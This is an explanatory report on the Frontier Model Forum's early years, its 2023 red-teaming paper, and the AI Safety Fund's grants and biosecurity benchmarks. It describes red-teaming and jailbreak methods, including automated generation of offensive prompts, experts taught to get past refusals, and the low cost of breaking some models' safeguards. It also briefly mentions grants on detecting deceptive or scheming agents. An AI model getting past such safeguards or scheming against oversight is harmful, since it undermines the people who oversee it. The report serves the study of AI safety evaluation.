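# The Frontier Model Forum's first months: its red-teaming brief and the AI Safety Fund

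## What was the Frontier Model Forum, and what did it announce in October 2023?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which competing AI companies work together on the safety of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and membership fees fund it. The members' experts agree on definitions and safety practices, and the firms share information about risks. The Forum has no regulatory power. On 25 October 2023, it named its first executive director, published a short paper on red teaming (deliberately probing an AI system for harmful abilities, outputs or weaknesses) and announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

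### The founding

In the summer of 2023 lawmakers in the United States and the European Union were still preparing binding rules for AI. That July the Forum's four founders, along with Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The founders later wrote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) that one of these commitments was to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in AI systems. The four announced the Forum on 26 July, "just days" after the commitments, according to Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023). CNN (2023) described the launch as part of a wider move towards voluntary guardrails, ahead of a push for legislation that it expected in the autumn.

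The companies set four aims for the Forum in its founding press release, hosted by Anthropic (2023). The first was to advance safety research, including independent and standardised tests of what models can do. The others were to identify best practices for building and releasing frontier models, to share knowledge about risks with governments, academics, civil society and other companies, and to support uses of AI against large social problems, such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats. The companies promised to concentrate in the first year on best practices, research and information sharing, with a public library of tests and benchmarks as the early research priority.

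The Frontier Model Forum no longer lists the fourth aim. It now has three mandates: best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing. In 2023 the founders wrote of "a wide range of potential risks", but the Forum now works mainly on large threats to public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

### What counts as a frontier model

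The founders defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can do many kinds of task and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Only organisations that developed and deployed such models could join. Read literally, this test is odd because a model becomes one of the existing models once it is released, so it cannot exceed them all. Four competitors also could not all be ahead of the most advanced model at the same time. The wording works better as a description of the next generation of systems, whose abilities nobody has yet measured.

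The Forum later adopted a more workable definition for membership. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least twelve months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. For example, if no model that has been widely available for a year or more scores above 60 on a set of tests, and the best model, released last month, scores 80, a company whose model scores 70 still has a frontier model. The Forum deliberately made the definition broader than the state of the art to include more firms with something to contribute.

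Legislators have instead set numerical thresholds. EU law uses 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, and California and New York use 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A company can work out whether a model exceeds such a threshold before anyone has tested it, but the threshold stays fixed as the technology advances. The Forum's definition changes with the field, but whether a model meets it depends on which benchmarks one picks.

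### The announcements of 25 October 2023

Five things came out that day, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park:

- Chris Meserole became the Forum's first executive director.
- The four companies and four philanthropic backers announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent researchers.
- The Forum published "What is Red Teaming?", which offers a common definition and a set of case studies.
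- The companies said that they were developing a process by which AI developers could tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities in their models, and about ways of dealing with them.
- They promised to set up an advisory board within months to help guide the Forum's strategy.

Only the appointment and the paper were complete on the day. The rest were undertakings.

The companies also called the fund an important part of keeping their White House pledge on outside discovery of vulnerabilities. Funding helps researchers look for flaws in a model, but it does not by itself give them access to the model or a way to report what they find.

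### Chris Meserole

Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative and was a fellow in the foreign policy programme. The initiative dated from 2018 and supported research on subjects such as bias, global inequality and democratic legitimacy, according to the biography in Federation of American Scientists' *Chris Meserole*. (The Federation wrote it to honour him with an award, so it is a friendly account.)

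His own work before 2023 was closer to security. He published and testified on the use of AI for surveillance and repression. He also co-led an international group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies had created. He organised a "track 2" (unofficial) dialogue between the United States and China on AI and national security, which emphasised safety and testing. His technical background is in computational social science and interpretable machine learning, the study of models whose workings people can follow. On this record, the founders chose a policy specialist with technical training who was used to bringing companies, officials and academics together, rather than a researcher from the laboratories that build frontier models.

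The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives Meserole a remit that repeats the Forum's four aims from July almost word for word: advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge and support the use of AI on society's biggest problems. The companies gave him no power to inspect a member's models or delay a release.

Meserole's statement was narrower than the remit. He said the most powerful models hold great promise, but that to realise it "we need to better understand how to safely develop and evaluate them". He treated the obstacle as a lack of knowledge. If nobody yet knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities, research grants and shared definitions are sensible first steps, and the rest of the day's announcements fit that diagnosis well. He did not address the possibility that a company knows of a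 danger and has commercial reasons to release the model anyway, which most of the Forum's critics had in mind.

### Who controls the Forum, and who pays for it

The Forum falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations such as chambers of commerce. Such associations may lobby freely, whereas charities normally fall under 501(c)(3), which tightly limits lobbying.

The member firms control the Forum. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, reproduced on Siviq, a website that republishes non-profits' filings. The first directors included Anna Makanju of OpenAI, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Nicklas Lundblad of Google. They worked an average of one hour a week for the Forum, according to the return. Meserole was the only member of staff until March 2024.

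By the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, its operating board had six directors, all employees of member firms. Four had jobs that mainly involved dealing with governments, with "policy" or "affairs" in their titles, including OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs.

The Forum's money comes from the same firms. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024, which ran from July 2023 to June 2024, and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The first year's tax return shows that nearly all of the $2 million was membership dues and that the Forum spent only about half of it. The Forum made no grants from this budget, because the AI Safety Fund had its own money and an outside administrator. The fund was about five times the Forum's first annual income. New members must commit to funding the Forum for at least three years, according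 to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, which gives the organisation some security but leaves it just as dependent on the companies.

### Can AI companies police themselves?

Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence and held a fellowship at Harvard, told Marketplace a week after the launch that treating the builders of AI models as the best judges of the harm they do was like "asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change". In Chowdhury's view, the companies know the technology best but have the wrong incentives for the job. But Chowdhury also said that companies need a safe place to compare practices, and called any attempt at collaboration "a step in the right direction", provided that governments and civil society could soon join.

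Chowdhury also pointed to a better model, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content moderation. The board gets its money from a trust that Meta does not control, and its decisions are enforceable. The Forum gets its money directly from its members, and it issues guidance that is not enforceable.

A broader version of the complaint appeared on the day of the October announcements. The British think tank IPPR, in *UK’s global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023), warned against trusting powerful corporations to "mark their own homework". Its economist Carsten Jung argued that self-regulation had already failed in social media and finance. IPPR was criticising governments for relying on voluntary commitments, and did not name the Forum. It wanted a national body with legal powers to supervise AI companies.

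The objection holds even without bad incentives, because a company that restrains itself loses out to one that doesn't. Harris (2024) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that after Facebook chose in 2018 to show its users fewer viral videos, TikTok attracted the audience for them. Facebook has been trying to win that audience back with viral videos of its own.

An industry body could in principle solve this problem if its rules were binding, since no member falls behind when all of them follow the same practice. The Forum's membership criteria are fairly demanding on paper. A firm must disclose its guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, and must show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. But the criteria include no penalty for a firm that joins and later weakens those reviews, and members still face competitive pressure. In April 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate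 Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas 2026) reported that Anthropic had abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, on the ground that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic had by then been a Forum member for almost three years. This is only one case, but a body like the Forum would have to prevent such cases if it were to stand in for regulation. Thomas proposes that the industry write binding rules under government oversight, as parts of the financial industry do.

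Other critics worried more that the Forum might influence the law than that it would fail to constrain its members. On the day of the launch, the headline of Confino (2023), *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, a report for Fortune, described the Forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The article itself was more measured. It relied on Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan said that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but to use it anyway, because the companies know how their models work and regulators "will always be behind". He thought policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

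The Forum's answer, given on its website, is that it provides public benefits and "does not engage in lobbying". Business associations are free to lobby, so the Forum chose this restriction. How much it excludes depends on what lobbying means. In the narrow sense, lobbying is pressing for or against particular legislation. Fagan's sense is much broader and would probably include some of what the Forum does openly. The Forum's mandates include supporting the development of standards and sharing knowledge with governments, and its publications include "Public Comments", the usual name for submissions to official consultations. The statement also does not limit what member firms do in their own names, and several of the Forum's board members do this work for them. Nor does it address the concern about self-policing, because an organisation that never contacts a legislator could still write standards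 that suit its members.

Three of the Forum's four founders have since sought a stronger body. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), citing The Information in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf but answers to a federal agency. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but went ahead without it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*,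 a Chinese summary of the same reporting, cites an unnamed person who had taken part in the Forum's work. This person doubted that such bodies really solve the problem of governing AI, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations to respond to public worry.

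## What does "What is Red Teaming?" say, and how well does it hold up?

The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* consists of one definition and four case studies. The companies announced it as a working group update, and it is now the earliest of the eighteen issue briefs in the Forum's *Publications* list. People in AI often recommended red teaming, but it was unclear what they meant by it, and the paper starts from that confusion.

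### The definition and the cycle

The Forum defines red teaming as a "structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The word "structured" presumably excludes casual experiments, although the paper does not say how much structure is enough. "Systems and products" covers more than the model, since a chatbot also has filters, hidden instructions and an interface, any of which can fail.

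A harmful capability is something a model could do, such as help plan a cyberattack, even if nobody has asked it to, while a harmful output is something it has produced, such as an insult. The paper doesn't explain "infrastructural threats", but it also mentions flaws in data and infrastructure, so the phrase probably covers dangers such as tampering with training data. None of the four case studies describes a test for such dangers.

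The term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a realistic attacker to find weaknesses and learn what an adversary could do. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the borrowed language fits AI badly. A security red team usually tries to get into a particular network, and it is fairly clear whether it got in. With a language model, somebody first has to decide what counts as a failure, and that depends on the organisation. A company selling a chatbot may worry about false answers or banned content, while a security agency worries about weapons.

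The Forum's paper also describes a cycle in which testers probe the system and developers use the results to decide what to measure at scale and what to mitigate, then run the tests again. Probing by hand shows that a problem exists, but not how common it is. To find that out, a developer can turn the testers' examples into a large set of prompts and count the failures. Running the same prompts after a fix shows whether the count has fallen.

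*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4o, a model that can speak. Testers found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which was unintended and could help with fraud. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and an automated test for any departure from the preset voices.

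Strictly speaking, only the probing is red teaming. CSET insists that red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it", so a company can truthfully say that it has red-teamed a model without having fixed anything.

### Four exercises under one name

Microsoft tested GPT-4 twice. After it learned of the unreleased OpenAI model in October 2022, more than 20 of its experts in law, policy, engineering, security and other fields explored the raw model, before Microsoft had added any safeguards. They also gave access to a small group of national security specialists and interviewed them. Later, as Microsoft developed its first GPT-4 product, Bing Chat, more than 50 experts tested Bing Chat with its safeguards in place. They worked in weekly rounds on the highest-priority features and risks, and passed their results to the teams responsible for measurement and mitigation.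 These testers started with a list of risks from the raw model and still found new ones. The paper's most useful lesson is probably that testing a model does not settle whether a product built on it is safe.

OpenAI's exercise, also on GPT-4, shows what a wide range of outsiders can add. From August 2022 the company recruited 41 researchers and professionals, mostly from thirteen fields that included fairness, law, education, chemistry and nuclear risk. They tested early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI says it reduced many of the risks they found, but acknowledges that some remain and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation. Microsoft and OpenAI were probing the same model within months of each other, which offered a rare chance to see whether two red teams find the same problems, but the Forum's paper doesn't compare their findings.

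Google DeepMind automated most of the work. One language model wrote questions for a chatbot version of DeepMind's Gopher model, and an automated scorer picked out the harmful replies. The advantage is that a model can write hundreds of thousands of questions, while human testers are limited by their own imagination.

Anthropic focused on biosecurity. Over six months in 2023, it spent more than 150 hours with experts who assessed whether its models could help somebody cause biological harm. Anthropic reasoned that one alarming answer is not enough for real harm, since an attacker would need reliable information across many tasks. It therefore first worked out with the experts which threats mattered, what obstacles an attacker normally faces, and which tasks would reveal a dangerous ability. The experts then probed the model at length through a secure interface without the monitoring used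 on the public versions, and Anthropic taught them how to get around the model's refusals. Anthropic used their findings in repeatable tests and mitigations, and was also setting up a way to disclose such risks to other developers. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the original cybersecurity practice because it starts from a particular attacker and aim.

### The 500,000 questions

The Google DeepMind case contains a large error. The Forum says the methods generated about 500,000 questions "that elicited offensive responses". The case summarises *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which the researchers asked 500,000 questions and only 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The Forum's figure is about 27 times too high, and the web version, *What is red teaming?*, repeats it.

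Perez and colleagues generated the questions by giving the questioning model the heading and start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and letting it continue. They kept every new item that contained a question mark. The Forum describes an extra step in which a scoring model first confirms that a question is likely to cause harm, but Perez and colleagues did not filter these 500,000 questions that way.

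The Forum also wrote that three more advanced methods made the questions harder for the chatbot while keeping them diverse. Perez and colleagues found this for only one, which puts a few earlier questions into the prompt as examples and favours those that worked. Training the questioner on its successful questions drew offensive replies about as often, but the questions were less varied. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the questioner for each offensive reply, raised the success rate above 40% at one setting, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked very well. A gentler setting produced questions about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human testers.

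The correction matters because the main thing automation adds is a failure rate. A few dozen experts can show that a chatbot is sometimes offensive, but measuring how often takes a large sample with a known total. The resulting rate also gives a developer a baseline for judging a fix. The Forum's sentence leaves out the total. The 3.7% figure depends on the accuracy of the scoring model, which Perez and colleagues warn can raise false alarms and miss real failures. The same 500,000 questions also produced 1,709 replies that repeated passages from the training data, a privacy problem that a search for insults would miss.

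### The two-to-three-year warning

Anthropic's experts found that the models could sometimes provide expert-level biological knowledge. This was infrequent in most areas, but larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that future models "without appropriate mitigations" could speed up the misuse of biology compared with existing tools such as search engines, and that this might happen within two to three years. Counting from the Forum's paper, that is October 2025 to October 2026.

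The forecast is hard to check because it applies only to models without safeguards. Developers have since added safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not refute it.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that developers, in their model reports, and government AI institutes now treat a major biological, chemical or cyber attack carried out with AI's help as a credible concern. But such an attack is still a forecast, since the paper's nine predictions are about how the first one may occur.

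Safeguards vary in strength from model to model. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. In November 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the testing company Gray Swan, put the chance of getting past the biological safeguards of Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 6.2% in a single attempt, and a determined attacker would try more than once.

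These refusal tests show whether a model will answer, but Anthropic's warning was about whether the answer helps more than a search engine would. The best evidence on that would be a controlled study comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. Broken safeguards alone are weak grounds for calling the forecast confirmed, but Anthropic identified early a risk that the field now takes seriously, and the forecast's condition about mitigations turned out to be the important part.

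### Is it a standard?

The Forum's paper defines red teaming but does not set a standard for it. It sets no minimum number of hours or testers, no result that a model must achieve before release, no rule about who does the testing and no duty to publish. The definition covers Anthropic's 150 hours of work on one subject, but it might also cover a single afternoon with a checklist. The case studies are the members' accounts of their own work, and none of them mentions a finding that delayed a release.

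*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against relying on the term. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, including all four of the Forum's, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, how to do it or how to judge whether it has succeeded. Some of the work called red teaming, including Microsoft's, seemed to them closer to open-ended exploration of a model than to a stress test. They quote the Forum's admission that the term lacks clarity and make the same criticism of the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Neither definition specifies who should take part or what should happen to the findings. They conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

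They found that all six exercises turned up problems and that none led to a decision not to release the model. This is less damning than it sounds, because a developer can reasonably fix a problem and then release the model. Companies are also more likely to publicise tests of models they release, so a sample of public reports will tend to miss models that companies quietly dropped.

Their complaint about disclosure is harder to answer. Developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases, and often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes worked. There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, especially in biology, but Feffer and colleagues point out that a company could safely publish what the exercise cost and which risks it did not examine. They also doubt that an internal team would ever recommend blocking a release,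 given its conflict of interest, while outside testers usually lack the power to block one.

They do not want companies to stop. In every case, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

CSET drew its recommendations from a workshop in December 2024, where people from companies, government and universities acknowledged that red teaming still had no best practices. CSET wants testers to state what they are measuring. Testers measuring how well safeguards work, for example, should compare the model's results with and without them. CSET also recommends testing whole systems, repeating the tests as models change, and having a body such as NIST, the US standards agency, collect and publish good practice. It discusses legal liability and narrow rules on particular harms as incentives for companies to do this, but concedes that liability would not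 necessarily make them more open.

Much of this asks for things the Forum's paper never promised. Its stated purpose was to help readers understand the techniques then in use, and it does, apart from the Gopher figures. Anthropic's contribution even calls red teaming "presently more art than science" and hopes for a standard process for comparing models. A fairer question is whether the Forum and its members later built one.

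### Later attempts at a common method

The Forum published early best practices for safety evaluations in July 2024, and two taxonomies of evaluations that December. The biology taxonomy narrows the meaning of red teaming considerably, to an adversarial, interactive test, generally done by people, that often simulates an attack and measures the risk that remains. It separates this from benchmarks, which are fixed, easily repeated sets of questions, and from controlled studies of how much a model helps its users. It also describes automated red teaming as still under development, which is hard to reconcile with the Gopher case in the 2023 paper. The distinctions are still useful, because a reader who knows which method a company used has a better idea of what its result can show.

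In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum was still describing practice more than prescribing it. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls itself a snapshot of current practices. Two months later, its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) listed standardised methods for assessing capabilities among the things members were still developing.

Ahmad and colleagues give practical advice that the 2023 paper lacks on choosing testers to suit the risks, deciding which version of the model they will see, giving them instructions and a format for recording results, and turning those results into evaluations. Testing a raw model reveals abilities early, but that model behaves differently from the product. Testing the released product shows how all the safeguards work together, but by then the public is already using it. Ahmad and colleagues, who are OpenAI researchers, agree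 with the Forum's critics about the limits of red teaming. They cite Feffer and colleagues when they warn that it is no cure-all, and say that it needs thresholds set from outside and some accountability for the risks it uncovers.

The closest thing to a common yardstick arrived in November 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes a way to rate jailbreaks, which are repeatable tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. It combines four scores:

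- how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
- how easily an attacker can put it to use
- how easily somebody else could discover it

A trick that takes weeks to find and yields only material found in textbooks should therefore rank well below a short prompt that enables many kinds of attack.

The scheme closely resembles one that Anthropic had drafted with partners that summer. SecurityBrief UK reported that the draft had five levels and four measures very similar to the Forum's, and that Anthropic saw no common standard for describing a jailbreak's severity. Several member firms contributed to the Forum's version, but it covers only cyber threats and is open to public comment until 21 December 2026. It will work as a common scale only if different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, which the Forum still has to test.

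Even a reliable scale would fix only part of the problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he knows the process well and has a stake in changing it. The Forum's framework could settle arguments about severity, but it does not require companies to fix anything by a certain date or specify how hard they must look for jailbreaks.

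Outside organisations have started to make the comparisons between models that Anthropic hoped for in 2023. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tested 39 models and found that all of them did worse under attack than in ordinary use. Gray Swan has published 78 model reports and draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. FAR.AI released its leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards, consisting entirely of defences that at least one developer already uses.

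## How did the AI Safety Fund work, and where did its money go?

The AI Safety Fund paid researchers outside the large AI companies to develop tests for the most advanced models. It awarded about $9.2 million in grants in two rounds between April 2024 and November 2025. Its best-known product is a virology test on which leading models outscored human specialists.

### The donors and their rules

Four philanthropic backers joined the four founding companies: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Estonian billionaire Jaan Tallinn. The Forum later listed Schmidt Sciences in place of Schmidt himself. Neither the Forum's 2023 announcement nor its later annual report gives the amount each donor contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies provided most of the fund or a small part of it.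 The total was also not settled, because the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed any money, according to a footnote in OpenAI's copy of the announcement.

The fund was mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques, especially ones that could detect dangerous capabilities. The companies counted it towards their White House pledge on outside testing. Applicants could come from universities, research institutes or startups anywhere in the world. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024) required them to study model versions already in use.

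This rule made the work simpler, because researchers could use the same access as any customer and the companies did not have to hand over secrets. But it meant that grantees could find dangers only after a model's release. This drawback is smaller for benchmarks, since a developer can run a finished set of questions on a model it has not yet released.

### Two rounds of grants

In October 2023 the companies promised a call for proposals within months, with grants soon afterwards. The fund instead started with an invitation-only round, which began in April 2024 and gave $4 million to 12 recipients, about $333,000 each on average. They worked on biosafety evaluations, ways of dealing with dangerous capabilities, and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI. Inviting researchers is quicker than running a competition, but it favours people the organisers already know.

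The fund promised to publish the recipients' names that July. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report describes the work of two grantees: SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and Nemesys Insights, a research company. Both finished their projects in early 2025, months before the second round of awards, so they were almost certainly funded in the first. The report does not name the other ten recipients.

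The open competition began in November 2024, almost thirteen months after the announcement, and consisted of three calls. The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity *RFP* (2024), or request for proposals, and its biosecurity *RFP* opened on the same day and closed on 20 January 2025. A third *RFP*, on AI agents and the authentication of AI-generated media, followed in December and closed on 31 January. The biosecurity call relaxed the rule on deployed models and also accepted work on applications and specialised tools such as biological design software.

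Applicants could ask for up to $600,000 under the first two calls and $500,000 under the third, for projects lasting up to a year. The criteria included practical impact, feasibility and a plan for getting feedback from other researchers. People without a track record could apply if their project was especially promising. The fund wanted grantees to release their work openly unless doing so could cause harm.

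The AI Safety Fund received more than 100 proposals. In November 2025, the Forum awarded over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000 each, and named them on 11 December in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Applicants had waited more than nine months for an award, a long time for research on the latest AI models.

| Main subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
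| AI agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by agents without access to their inner workings |
| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
| AI agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of agents |
| AI agents | SecureBio | Tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Biology | California Institute of Technology | AI detection of "protein mimetic" biological threats |
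| Biology | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity |
| Biology | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | How well people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and human study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risks from agents that can operate a computer |
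| Language models in general | FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in large language models |

The Forum listed synthetic content as one of this round's subjects, but none of the eleven titles mentions it. SecureBio and Nemesys won money in both rounds. If the projects began when the Forum made the awards, they would have to finish by around November 2026 under the one-year limit.

The two rounds total about $9.2 million. The annual report puts the whole fund at $12 million, leaving up to $2.8 million before running costs, which the report does not specify. In the report's opening letter, however, the executive director wrote that the Forum had "allocated" more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund. The report does not explain why this exceeds the total of the two rounds, but it might include administration or money that the Forum had set aside but not yet awarded.

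The Forum plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. Its current page, *AI Safety Fund*, lists only the two rounds. It shows no grants from 2026 and no news after December 2025.

### The virology test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with academic partners and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The test measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. This skill is "dual-use" because it helps researchers study viruses to prevent disease but could also help someone make a dangerous virus.

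The test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images. Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions. They aimed for questions that a web search would not answer, including some that depend on the unwritten know-how people pick up in a laboratory. The questions are multiple choice, but more than one option can be right, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* reports that, at publication in 2025, human experts averaged 22.1%, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and all but one of the leading models beat the experts. According to TIME, the experts answered questions in their own declared areas, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. When the researchers compared o3 with each virologist on questions from that person's speciality, o3 did better than 94% of them.

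The experts' low average mostly reflects how hard the questions are. The best model also got more than half of them wrong, so anyone relying on it in a laboratory would often have received bad advice. But a novice usually has no virologist to ask. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who worked on the test, told TIME that the results made him a "little nervous", because almost anyone could now get expert advice from a model without being questioned about their motives.

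The test's developers recommended that companies keep the most dangerous virology skills out of public systems and offer them only to researchers whose identity and institution they have checked. The Center for AI Safety, which helped build the test and so has an interest in showing its influence, reported that xAI added safeguards because of the study. A change at a named company is still a fairly concrete outcome for a research grant.

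Other researchers soon used the test too. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. On the text-only virology questions, the best score more than quadrupled over the period, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) used the test to study models whose weights anyone can download.

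Developers were still using the test in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a new model, Beam, among the highest performers on the text-only questions, where experts score 21.1%. The report counts 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which need images. Beam's result covers only the remaining 107, so it is not directly comparable with the 2025 scores, which cover all 322 questions.

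Beam's developers also point out that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, and does not show that a model could help somebody through the whole process of misuse. A person can get good advice and still fail in the lab. In June 2025 the Forum announced a study that addresses this gap in its *Latest from the FMF*. Novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with help from a leading AI model and others with only the internet. The Forum was funding the study with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and did not describe it as an AI Safety Fund grant. An independent board of biosafety and security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them.

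### The bacterial threat benchmark

Nemesys researchers argued in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) that a long list of unconnected biology questions can give a false picture of risk. A model could fail 75% of the questions, but if the 25% it answered correctly covered everything needed for one dangerous task, its low score would be misleadingly reassuring.

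They also objected that earlier benchmarks concentrated on sophisticated threats, although less skilled attackers are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. They added that the benchmarks left out the non-biological parts of an attack, such as avoiding detection.

Ackerman and colleagues therefore divided a bacterial attack into broad categories of activity, broke these into specific tasks, and asked what an attacker would need to find out to complete each one. Every prompt in the benchmark belongs to a task, so a developer can see at which stage a model would help an attacker most and put safeguards there.

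To fill in this structure, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from the web, red teaming and existing benchmarks. They cut these to 1,010 by removing duplicates, checking the quality of the rest, and judging whether each prompt was a good indicator of "uplift", the extra help a model gives beyond ordinary sources such as search engines.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) then tried the benchmark on one frontier model, had people assess the answers, and concluded that it was a workable way to gauge a model's risk quickly. The evidence is modest because the developers were judging their own tool on a single model. They also concede that, as far as they know, nobody who designs such benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the designers have to reason from past cases and may miss a route that a determined attacker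 would find.

### How independent was the fund?

The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit consultancy founded in 1997, administered the fund for its first year and a half. Meridian worked on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health, and had no obvious stake in AI. It had support from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grant-making experience. *AI titans throw a (tiny) bone to AI safety researchers* (2023), an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, pointed out that the Forum had not named the committee's members or said how many there were.

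Company experts are useful on such a committee because they know which tests are missing, but they would also be advising on research that could embarrass their employers. The fund had a conflict-of-interest policy and told applicants in its calls for proposals that critical views of the funders would not rule them out.

This arrangement ended when Meridian ran out of money. The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it would close by the end of September, although the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a decline in work and the funding climate for American non-profits, and said it would lay off most of its staff. The Forum then took over the fund.

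Applicants in the second round had therefore sent their proposals to an independent administrator but heard back from the companies' own association. The Forum said the grantees were chosen through "a rigorous review process", but it named no reviewers and did not mention the advisory committee. Meridian may have done most of the selection before it closed, in which case the handover changed little for this round. The handover matters more for the remaining money, which the Forum will distribute without an outside administrator.

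The research shows little sign of interference. The virology test produced awkward results for two of the fund's donors, OpenAI and Google, and its developers called for limits on what such companies offer the public. FAR.AI, which received a grant in the second round, has since shown that the safeguards on one of Google's models were weak.

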